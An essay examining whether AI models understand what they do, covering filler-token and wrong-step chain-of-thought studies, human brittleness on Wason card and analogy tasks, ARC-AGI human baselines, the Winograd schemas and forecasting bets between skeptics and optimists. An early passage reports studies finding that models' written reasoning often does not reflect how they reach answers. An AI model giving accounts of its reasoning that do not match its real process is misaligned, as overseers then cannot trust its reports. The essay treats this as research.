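Some studies used filler tokens, meaningless symbols such as dots. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), researchers at New York University found that a string of dots could work in place of written steps. The dots can help because a language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so extra tokens let it do more. But they didn't help with longer problems when the researchers mixed two kinds of training examples. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested large open models and found modest gains. With 50 dots, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 21.1% to 24.1% on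 one task and from 61% to 70% on another. Dots placed before the question did not help, presumably because the model had nothing to work on yet.

Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested wrong steps instead of empty ones. In *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025), the group trained small networks on worked solutions produced by a conventional problem-solving program. Networks trained on steps that had nothing to do with the problem did about as well as networks trained on the correct steps, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problems. Networks trained only on correct steps sometimes reached the right answer through invalid steps.

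Quanta Magazine also reports on a 2025 study of leading open reasoning models, which found that 30% to 60% of their reasoning steps had very little effect on the final answer. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told the magazine that he doubts the usual training encourages faithful steps, since it rewards the model for its answers.

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to stop describing these steps as thinking. Kambhampati himself hypothesizes that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the steps work like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. The words needn't be true or even relevant as long as they make the right answer more likely.

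Bubeck, of OpenAI, disagrees. He told Quanta that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and pointed to the chain of thought that OpenAI released for the model's solution to the unit distance problem. But the released text is a summary that two experts rewrote with the help of another AI model, and OpenAI does not publish the raw text. Readers can use the summary to check that the proof is sound, but they can't tell from it how the model found the proof.

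The experiments with wrong steps are good evidence that a chain of thought doesn't have to mean anything to be useful. They are weaker evidence about leading models, because they used small networks that each learned a narrow kind of problem. If 30% to 60% of the steps barely matter, the rest matter at least somewhat. The content of some steps clearly matters. DeepSeek-R1 counts the letters in a word by spelling it out, and a row of dots probably couldn't replace those letters.

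Kambhampati's hypothesis of approximate retrieval explains why models improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and generate as many training examples as they want. It doesn't explain as well how models write proofs that no one had written before. Kambhampati can say that the models assemble these proofs from familiar pieces, but then he needs to specify what kinds of problem can't be solved that way.

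Unfaithful steps don't show that a model lacks understanding. The network that adds on a circle had a general method without ever writing an explanation. A model could have a good method and describe it badly, just as a model can give the right answer to a ConceptARC puzzle by using an unintended rule.

Outsiders can't say how much of what the leading models do comes from general methods and how much from large collections of partial rules. Finding out would require the kind of analysis that Nanda and colleagues did for addition, but the inner workings of those models are trade secrets, according to Quanta Magazine.

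## How brittle are people on the same tests?

People's scores on the same tests help us interpret a model's failures. If people who understand a subject also fail a reworded or unfamiliar question, a model's failure on that question is weak evidence that the model does not understand.

### Performance and competence

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. English speakers know how relative clauses work, but most of them get lost in "the cheese that the mouse that the cat chased ate was stale" because they run out of working memory.

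Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish performance from competence in machines, as psychologists already do in infants and animals. For example, babies drop their favorite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. Apparently they expect things to fall, and drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

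Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers never learn to speak, but perhaps only because their vocal tracts aren't suited to speech. So researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned its grammar.

Without a check of this kind, people could use the distinction to excuse any failure by saying that the model really has the ability. The claim is worth taking seriously when someone can identify the obstacle, remove it and show that the model then succeeds. OpenAI did roughly this when it changed two memory settings and nearly tripled its model's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

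Performance can also overstate competence, as when a student cheats on an exam. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, complain that researchers who study language models almost always look for this error and rarely check whether performance understates competence. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares three reasoning models with people on the ConceptARC puzzles and criticizes treating accuracy as a measure of competence. The models' stated rules showed that accuracy sometimes overstates and sometimes understates their competence on those puzzles.

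### Giving people and machines a fair test

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons fairer. Researchers can give machines human limits, for example by passing images through a model of the eye. They can give people a machine's limits, such as having to pick from a fixed list of labels. Or they can adapt the material to each test-taker, as psychologists do when they reward rats with water and adults with money.

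One supposedly basic difference between human and machine vision disappeared when researchers adapted the test images to the networks. People can recognize an object in a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks below a certain size, when their accuracy drops sharply. In the original study, networks' accuracy on the same pieces declined gradually, and the researchers concluded that human and machine vision work in fundamentally different ways. But they had used people's responses to choose the pieces. When another team chose pieces using networks' responses, the networks' accuracy dropped sharply too.

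Firestone also found a difference between people and networks that his rules could not explain. In one study, nine image networks learned to judge whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they did little better than guessing when judging whether two shapes were the same. People find that task trivial, and they had the same two answers to choose from as the networks. He considers this a real gap in the networks of that time.

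The best example of an unfair test for language models involves nested grammar. In "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the verb "are" must agree with "keys" despite the nouns in between. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult sentences of this type better than language models. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no introduction to the task. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people were tested on.

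The original comparison was between people who had practiced and models that had not. Even if the examples taught the models the answer, practice could have done the same for the people.

The form of a question can also hide an ability. Researchers can ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, or they can check which one the model assigns a higher probability. Hu and Frank found that models often did better on the second test, which doesn't require them to judge grammar. Similarly, children speak grammatically long before they can discuss grammar.

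### Comparison with an idealized person

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) thinks that critics of neural networks often judge them against an exaggerated idea of human ability, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". The same bias has a history in animal research, where children have taken tests on a familiar adult's lap while strangers tested chimpanzees through Plexiglas.

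One of his examples is "choice blindness". In experiments, people choose between options, and after a distraction the researchers hand them one they didn't choose. Most people readily explain why they chose it, often without noticing the switch. Some models' chains of thought also don't match the real cause of their answers, but this alone doesn't distinguish models from people.

People also take shortcuts. Some players of the video game Fallout 4 spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues because each one earned a few points. We blame the game's designers for rewarding the wrong thing and don't conclude that the players misunderstood the game.

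Buckner's charge is fair against critics who assume, without checking, that people would do well. It doesn't apply to studies that measured people, such as Lewis and Mitchell's work on letter-string puzzles, where people handled unfamiliar alphabets much better than the models of the time did.

### Four cards

The best-known example of human brittleness comes from a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other.

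The answer is D and 7. A D with anything but a 3 behind it would break the rule, and so would a 7 with a D behind it. The 3 doesn't need to be turned over, because the rule allows any letter behind it. Most people choose D alone or D and 3.

Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, combined 228 experiments:

| Version of the puzzle | Experiments | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
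| Abstract, such as letters and numbers | 104 | 19% |
| Everyday, such as destinations and means of transport | 44 | 29% |
| Social rules that someone may be breaking | 80 | 64% |

Even these figures overstate how well people did, because they include only participants who made one of four standard selections. In one experiment, 20 of 351 people chose the correct pair, which is 9% of those who made a standard selection and 6% of all participants.

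A typical social rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The cards then stand for drinkers, and people easily see that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Nautilus reports that 75% of participants solved such a version in 1982. The social version has the same logical form as the abstract puzzle, but the task differs slightly because it asks people to catch rule-breakers. The everyday version comes closer to changing only the content, and it helps much less.

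Some of the mistakes may come from the wording, because people don't always use "if" as logicians do. Someone who takes the rule to mean that D and 3 always go together has a reason to turn over the 3. As with the ambiguous math problems, their answer may be right for the question as they understood it. But mathematicians know the logical meaning of "if", and in one study fewer than half of those tested solved an abstract version.

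### People and models on the same new problems

In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave card puzzles and two other kinds of logic problem to 985 people and five language models. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorized the answers.

A content effect is a change in accuracy that depends on what a problem is about rather than on its logic. Suppose all dogs are pets and some pets are brown. It doesn't follow that some dogs are brown, because the brown pets might all be cats, but many people say it does because the conclusion is true. Few would make the same mistake if "brown" were replaced with "cats", so that the conclusion became "some dogs are cats". In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

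People and all five models were more accurate on arguments like these when the correct answer matched what one would expect of the world. Both groups did well on easier problems, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, and content did not significantly affect accuracy there. The models were also less confident on the arguments and easy problems that people took longer to answer.

The card puzzles were the hardest task for both people and models. Participants had to choose exactly two cards, so guessing would succeed one time in six. Overall, people did not do significantly better than that. Only the slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds, beat chance, and only when the rule was realistic. The models were generally more accurate than people. They too did better with realistic rules, though for two of the five models this difference was only marginally significant.

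Most people in this study reasoned better about familiar content, so they too would fail the standard of some critics, who have argued that a system that does this is not really reasoning.

The models date from 2023 or earlier and answered without a chain of thought, so the comparison is weak evidence about current reasoning models. The people were online workers paid £2.50 for a task that most finished within ten minutes, and some may not have tried hard. Lampinen and colleagues offered a second group a 50 pence bonus for solving the card puzzle, but it made no significant difference.

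### The general and the tumor

People also often fail to apply a solution they already know to a new kind of problem. In Gick and Holyoak (1980), *Analogical Problem Solving*, participants read about a general who wants to capture a fortress but cannot send his whole army down one road. He divides it into small groups, which arrive along many roads at once. Participants then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumor with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path.

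The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. When researchers tell people that the military story may help, about 75% typically find this solution. Without the hint, many people never make the connection, even though they have just read the story.

The hint tells people to use something they already know and adds nothing about rays or tumors. People who solved the problem only after the hint could therefore apply the idea but hadn't noticed that it was relevant. The models that nearly solved the public ARC-AGI-3 games when given general advice on scientific method may have been in a similar position. If we counted every failure to transfer an idea unprompted as a lack of understanding, we would have to say that many of the college students in these experiments didn't understand the idea.

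### What "humans score 100%" means

The ARC Prize Foundation describes its ARC-AGI-3 games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. The designers revised or dropped games that did not meet this standard. The 100% figure does not mean that a typical person solves every game.

A game can meet it even if most people would fail. Suppose only one person in five can finish a certain game. The probability that at least two of ten testers finish it is

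1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹,

or about 62%. If we judged AI in the same way, we would give it credit for any game that two out of ten models could finish.

ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the secret ones. All 10 people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. Across all 25 games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

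The scoring baseline is also higher than an average player's performance. For each level, the foundation at first compared an AI with the second-best person. It later switched to the median, partly because one lucky run could set a standard that was very hard to match. But the median leaves out people who didn't complete the level, which is partly why OpenAI estimates that the average tester scores only 48% on the public games.

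Even by that figure, people scored far higher than the models of March 2026. The distinction matters more now, because GPT-6 Astra's best score of 99.9% is probably far above what an average person would score on the secret games.

These scores may also understate what people can do. Testers had about 20 minutes per game, but according to *ARC-AGI-3*, half of their unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, so many people evidently gave up. They earned $5 for each game they finished in a 90-minute session, which may have encouraged them to leave hard games for easier ones. The foundation excluded a few who did this to an extreme, but others might have finished more games if they had kept trying.

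People also average well below the 97% and 98% that two testers scored on the first ARC-AGI puzzles. In *H-ARC*, LeGris and Vong (2024) tested 1,729 people on the 800 public puzzles and found an average of 76.2% on the training set and 64.2% on the harder evaluation set. OpenAI's o3 scored at best 87.5% on private puzzles, which is below the two testers but above the larger group's averages. The puzzles differed, so this does not prove that o3 beat the average person, but it shows that the comparison depends heavily on which people o3 is measured against.

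### Are people's failures the same kind of failure?

A skeptic can accept these numbers and still doubt that people and models fail for the same reasons. One argument is that human mistakes follow a pattern. In the abstract card puzzle, about three-quarters of the standard selections were either the first card named in the rule or both named cards. Ragni and colleagues compared each experiment with 10,000 simulations in which people chose each card independently, and found that the real selections were more predictable. They explain this with a model in which people first look for cards that could confirm the rule and only sometimes think of cards that could refute it.

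Such people have a consistent but incomplete method. GPT-4o seems different, because it contradicted its own judgments about a third of the time when it checked examples it had produced. But models can also fail consistently. GPT-4 was almost always wrong on one version of the Alice problem and almost always right on another.

People can also learn from correction, and usually accept the answer to the card puzzle once someone explains it. Models can improve this way too. A few worked examples took Chinchilla, one of the models in Lampinen's study, from strongly biased answers to nearly perfect ones on the easy problems, though examples did not remove content effects in general. The improvement lasts only while the examples are in the prompt, unless developers train the model further. A person may remember the lesson for years, but judging by the mathematicians' scores, even long training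 in logic doesn't always carry over to a new puzzle.

The skeptics have a stronger case on how much experience people and AI systems need. The Go program AlphaGo played more than 100 million games against itself, while Buckner estimates that its opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that we undercount human experience. At 10 to 12 images a second, a baby who plays with a toy for ten minutes sees it 6,000 to 7,200 times, and the brain may replay the experience during sleep. He suggests counting such a session as tens of thousands of examples instead of one.

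That is a reasonable correction for vision, although seeing one toy thousands of times teaches less about toys in general than seeing thousands of different toys. The correction helps less with Go, because Lee would have had to replay every game in his head about 2,000 times to match AlphaGo's total. People seem to learn much more from each example, which is an advantage under Chollet's definition of intelligence. But that advantage is in learning an ability, and a system that learned slowly may still use the ability reliably.

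People and models can get similar scores for different reasons. On the card puzzle, people more often chose the two cards named in the rule, while models more often chose a card that the rule doesn't apply to, such as the F. Even where the mistakes match, the models may have copied them from text that people wrote. Lampinen and colleagues consider this possibility, but also that both people and models may learn to expect believable conclusions because most of what they encounter is believable. They suggest testing the two explanations by changing what models train on.

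## Have the skeptics moved the goalposts, and what result would refute them?

When AI succeeds at a task that skeptics thought required understanding, they usually conclude that the task didn't require it. Their critics call this the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Around 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet.

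Chess is the standard example of moved goalposts. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat every human player would need general intelligence. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 and could do almost nothing else. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) write in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that people had not thought chess was essential to building an intelligent agent, but Hofstadter evidently had. People still had good reason to change their minds about chess, because engineers knew how Deep Blue worked and could see that fast search was enough to win. We need to know what skeptics said beforehand to judge whether they have moved the goalposts unfairly.

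### The Winograd schemas

*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed a test made of sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The program must identify which object "it" refers to. If we change "big" to "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that always picks the last noun will be right about half the time.

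Their strongest claim was that anything that answers such questions correctly is very probably "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". They preferred the weaker claim that it is behaving in a way we would say shows thinking in people. They expected hand-built stores of knowledge to be the most likely to succeed, but if statistics over large amounts of text worked better, they wrote, "so be it".

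Statistical methods did work better. In the only competition, held in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58%. By late 2019, a language model with extra training on such problems had scored 90.1% on a standard set of 273 sentences. People mostly score between 90% and 96% on such tests.

In 2022, Davis and Morgenstern joined Kocijan, Marcus and one other author in concluding that the test was easy for people and easy to grade, but not an adequate test of common sense. They say it was a mistake to assume that a machine would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.

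In February 2011 Hofstadter warned Davis that people would find clever techniques for beating the challenge "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". In 2013 several researchers suggested making programs explain their answers. Later models that chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues corrected for accidental clues and lax grading in 2021, the scores of existing models dropped significantly.

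The designers did change their minds about what a pass proves after programs had passed. They did it openly and admitted the error, which people who accuse skeptics of moving the goalposts don't usually acknowledge. But three experts on common sense had called it "wildly implausible" that statistics could settle their hardest example, and statistical methods did well on the test as a whole. The next confident claim that some task requires understanding therefore deserves less trust. Kocijan and colleagues also suggest replacing the test with tasks that are harder to grade, such as free-form questions about a long document. Shortcuts would be less of a problem on such tasks, but forecasts about them would also be harder to refute.

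### The prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed

In January 2020 Marcus published a list of prompts that GPT-2 had completed badly. In one, someone adds a trophy to the two already on a table, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. GPT-3 got many of these prompts right, so in August he and Davis published new ones that it got wrong. In one of these, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

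In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander reran a sample of both lists on a newer version of GPT-3. He reports in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* that it got five to seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed right, depending on how strictly he graded, and 4.5 of six that the earlier version of GPT-3 had failed. He saw a cycle in which a company releases a model, Marcus finds easy tasks it fails and says they take real intelligence, a bigger model does them, and Marcus finds harder ones.

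In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus replied that newer models had fixed some examples but none of the general problems, such as physical and social reasoning. Davis also criticized Alexander for retesting only the prompts the older model had failed. Suppose two equally good models each answer any prompt correctly half the time, at random. If we retest only the first model's failures, the second model will get half of them right and look much better. When Davis reran the full set of GPT-3 questions, he found a more modest improvement, and some answers had gotten worse.

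In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift*, Marcus also objects that Alexander portrayed him as claiming that GPT's failures "prove" statistical AI is a dead end. He was indeed milder in his essay on GPT-2, where he wrote that the approach had failed so far and that it was time to consider investing in others.

Alexander's actual bet was with a reader called Vitor, about image generators. Vitor thought they made mistakes because they lacked an internal world model, while Alexander expected bigger models to fix the mistakes within three years. The index page *Gary Marcus* lists two later posts, *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* and *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. The second title suggests that the first announcement was premature, but Alexander now says he has won.

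Marcus offered Alexander a different bet, that he and Davis, given a day with GPT-4, would still find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. It would have been very hard for Marcus to lose, because the bet set no error rate. If GPT-4 were right 99% of the time, two people who tried 1,000 prompts would find about ten failures. Marcus similarly says in *GPT 5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming* that he would have been impressed if a week had passed without people finding "boatloads of ridiculous errors". When hundreds of millions of people use a model, even one error per million answers would produce plenty of errors to find.

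*Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) makes the more easily checked claim that a language model never learns an algorithm for multiplication. Marcus cited a network that, after training on 50 million arithmetic records, got 85% of five-digit multiplications right and did worse on longer ones. Researchers can test the claim by looking inside networks, and the closest results so far are mixed. Nikankin's models subtracted using a collection of partial rules, while Nanda's small network learned a general method for modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock.

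Some skeptics have conceded a point. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, admitted that GPT-3 refuted his intuitions about what such a network could do. He added that nobody was using it to answer email or write articles, because it had no way to represent what people intend to say, but people now use its successors for both.

### The lists for 2029 and 2027

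Marcus has also made forecasts that other people can score. In 2022, after Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029, Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered him a $100,000 bet on five things that AI would still be unable to do that year:

- watch a movie and say accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
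- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Marcus loses if AI manages at least three. In June 2024 he added that a single system has to do all three. This makes the bet easier for him to win, but he dated the change, and he had already written in the original post that the bet was about the "general" in AGI.

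On December 30, 2024, Marcus agreed to a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The list includes four of the five earlier tasks, all but cooking, which depends on robots. The new tasks include learning almost any new video game within hours and writing legal briefs without invented cases. Three others are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he loses. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000) to break even on average.

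Both deadlines are still ahead. On September 3, 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks (quoted in gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*). The mathematical task may be the closest to being achieved. AI can write millions of lines of Lean, but the bet is about translating existing papers, and under its amended rules a system has to get 20 out of 20 right. A system with a 95% chance of translating each paper correctly would have only a 36% chance of passing (0.95²⁰).

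In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning that bet, which is for 2027. They expected him to lose the one for 2029, giving a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of his five earlier tasks before 2030.

One reason is that Brundage can miss only two tasks, so he needs at least one of the Pulitzer, the Oscar and the Nobel. Most people who understand novels could never write a prizewinning one, so if Brundage loses because of those three tasks, we will learn very little about whether AI understands what it reads. The movie task, however, goes back to an article Marcus wrote in 2014, so that goalpost hasn't moved in twelve years.

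### When is it fair to blame the test?

A single failed prediction rarely refutes a theory, because the prediction also depends on other assumptions. In the early 19th century, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws. They kept the laws, questioned their assumption that they knew of all the planets, and worked out where another one would have to be. In 1846 they found Neptune within about a degree of the predicted spot. Mercury also strayed from its calculated path, and astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory.

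The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell such cases apart. Scientists may protect the core of a research program by changing other assumptions, but the changes should lead to new predictions, and some of these should come true. If they only explain away bad results, the program is degenerating.

The skeptics' core belief is that current AI lacks understanding and will therefore be unreliable. When AI passes a test, they drop the assumption that the test required understanding. This has sometimes led to successful predictions. If models had beaten the Winograd schemas with shortcuts, removing the shortcuts should have lowered their scores, and it did. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) predicted that the model would do best where answers can be verified and have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. That autumn, Epoch AI's trials of Astra models found much the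 same pattern. Marcus deserves credit for this, but the pattern can also be explained without reference to understanding, because developers can train a model more easily when a program can check its answers.

Marcus's reaction to Astra's symbolic notes on the ARC games is less convincing. He called them "extraordinarily vindicating" because he has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world. But in 2022 he also wrote that a big Transformer, the type of network behind language models, does not create a theory of the world on its own. Unless OpenAI built in something that outsiders can't see, Astra's notes are evidence against that claim. If Marcus treats both the lack of a world model and the presence of a successful one as support for his view, no result on this point could count against him.

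### Replacing a beaten test

A test is a proxy for a broader ability, so it is fair to drop one that systems have passed by using a shortcut, especially if skeptics gave their reason for doubting it beforehand. In 2019, five years before o3 did well on his first puzzles, Chollet argued that developers can produce skill by adding training data. ARC Prize was therefore acting on a long-standing concern when it replaced the puzzles.

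Still, someone who keeps replacing tests can avoid ever being proved wrong. One check is how long each version lasts. The first lasted about five years. The second appeared in March 2025, and by July 2026 GPT-5.6 was scoring over 90% on it, according to Alberto's post *OpenAI GPT-5.6* in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The third lasted six months if we count Astra's score with the provider adapter. Three cases are not many, and AI companies may now be preparing for these tests. But if the puzzles required something that current AI cannot acquire, we would not expect each version to last less time than the one before.

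A reader of Alberto's post took a harder line that July, writing that ARC-AGI can refute the claim that a model has human-level intelligence but can never prove it. The reader credited this approach to Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. The reader added that even a GPT score of 100% on the third version would "still be irrelevant", because developers always prepare their models with similar games.

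The reader made the comment two months before Astra's 99.9% result, so it wasn't an excuse for that result, and practice on similar games is a reasonable worry. But by Bayes' rule, if failing is evidence of a lack of understanding, passing must be evidence against it.

The reader could answer that, with enough practice, nearly all systems without understanding would pass. A pass would then be uninformative, but a low score might show only that the developers hadn't prepared the model yet. Popper would also want to know what could refute the reader's own view. The reader's comment doesn't include such a test, but the reader could have described games that no developer could have prepared for and accepted a high score on them as a refutation.

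Alberto similarly leaves himself room not to concede. He writes that AGI will not have arrived until AI has beaten every version of ARC-AGI, and that "even then, we may have to wait".

### The optimists' excuses

People who expect AI to keep improving can also protect their view from any bad result, by blaming the harness or promising that the next model will fix the problem. Blaming the harness was fair for ARC-AGI-3, because OpenAI tested its explanation by changing two settings. Hacker News user intenex likewise called GPT-5.6's official score of 7.8% misleading, but then argued that if a harness lets a model get a nearly perfect score on the benchmark, the two together are in a sense "effectively AGI". That argument treats a test as if it were the thing it stands for, an error that the designers of the Winograd schemas later admitted to.

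As for promises about the next model, Marcus notes that Musk said in 2015 that truly self-driving cars were two years away, and said much the same every year until at least 2022. *2025 in AI predictions* marks several optimistic forecasts as false, including a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI did solve such a problem the following autumn, but the forecast had a date and a number, so anyone could see that it had failed.

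The overall record does not suggest that optimists are usually far too early. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Forecasters with the best records in geopolitics underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months took six to 18.

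### Proofs that nobody understands

After AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, De Toffoli and Duede questioned the proof's value. They write that mathematicians have traditionally been able to grasp a proof, discuss its ideas and check it without trusting anyone else. They acknowledge that many mathematicians regard formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line, as the ideal, but suggest that the flood of AI-written ones may lead mathematicians to choose a new ideal. The introduction to their article says that a proof must give people insight and understanding, which the AI "proofs" have not done.

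Proposing a new standard just after AI has met the old one looks very much like the AI effect, though the complaint behind the new standard is decades old. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check far more cases than a person could. Three years later the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof too long for anyone to survey is different in kind from a traditional proof.

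De Toffoli and Duede also discuss whether people understand the proof, while the skeptics' prediction was about whether a machine without understanding could solve new problems. A correct proof that teaches us nothing may disappoint mathematicians, but the machine that produced it still solved the problem.

### A prediction that can fail

A skeptic and an optimist could settle more of their dispute by agreeing on terms before a test. Here is an example based on the task of reading a novel, which is on both of Marcus's lists:

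| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| System | One general-purpose model on sale on January 1, 2028, with a harness that both sides have approved |
| Task | Answer 200 questions in its own words about 20 novels |
| Novelty condition | Authors write the novels after the model's release and keep them offline. Each novel has two versions with different events and different right answers, and a coin toss decides which one to use |
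| Human baseline | 200 adults, ten per novel, who read the same version and earn a bonus for accuracy |
| Threshold | The skeptic loses if the model scores no more than 5 points below the human average, and wins if it scores more than 15 points below. Anything between is a draw |
| Date | June 30, 2028 |
| If the skeptic loses | The skeptic concedes that this kind of AI can follow new stories about as reliably as people, whatever it lacks inside |
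| If the optimist loses | The optimist concedes that the model cannot do this reliably, and may not blame the harness or count a future model |

The two versions work like a pair of Winograd sentences. The usual answer is wrong in one version, so a model that guesses from what usually happens in novels will do badly. The authors grade all the answers without knowing which came from people.

With 200 questions, luck is unlikely to decide the result. Suppose people average 90%. The score of an equally good model would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200)), so it would fall more than 5 points short only about 1% of the time. A model whose true accuracy was 75% would come within 5 points less than once in 1,000 tries. (Both figures assume that mistakes on different questions are independent.)

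The margin should depend on the task. *AI and Its Consequences* describes an AI chess arbiter that must be about as reliable as a careful person who knows the rules and must miss no more than 1% of blatant violations.

Each side should also write down how likely it thinks the model is to pass. If the skeptic says 10% and the optimist says 80%, a pass favors the optimist by 8 to 1, and a failure favors the skeptic by 4.5 to 1 (0.9/0.2). If both say 80%, they don't disagree about this task and should choose another one.

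Even careful forecasts can be hard to score. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI progress, made ten predictions about what AI would do that year, giving some an 80% chance and others 20%. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Cotra, 2026), published that August, she judged one of them, about getting an AI paper into a top mathematics journal, to be more ambiguous than she had assumed. The skeptic and the optimist should therefore agree on judges before the test, and let the judges read the questions before anyone sees the answers.
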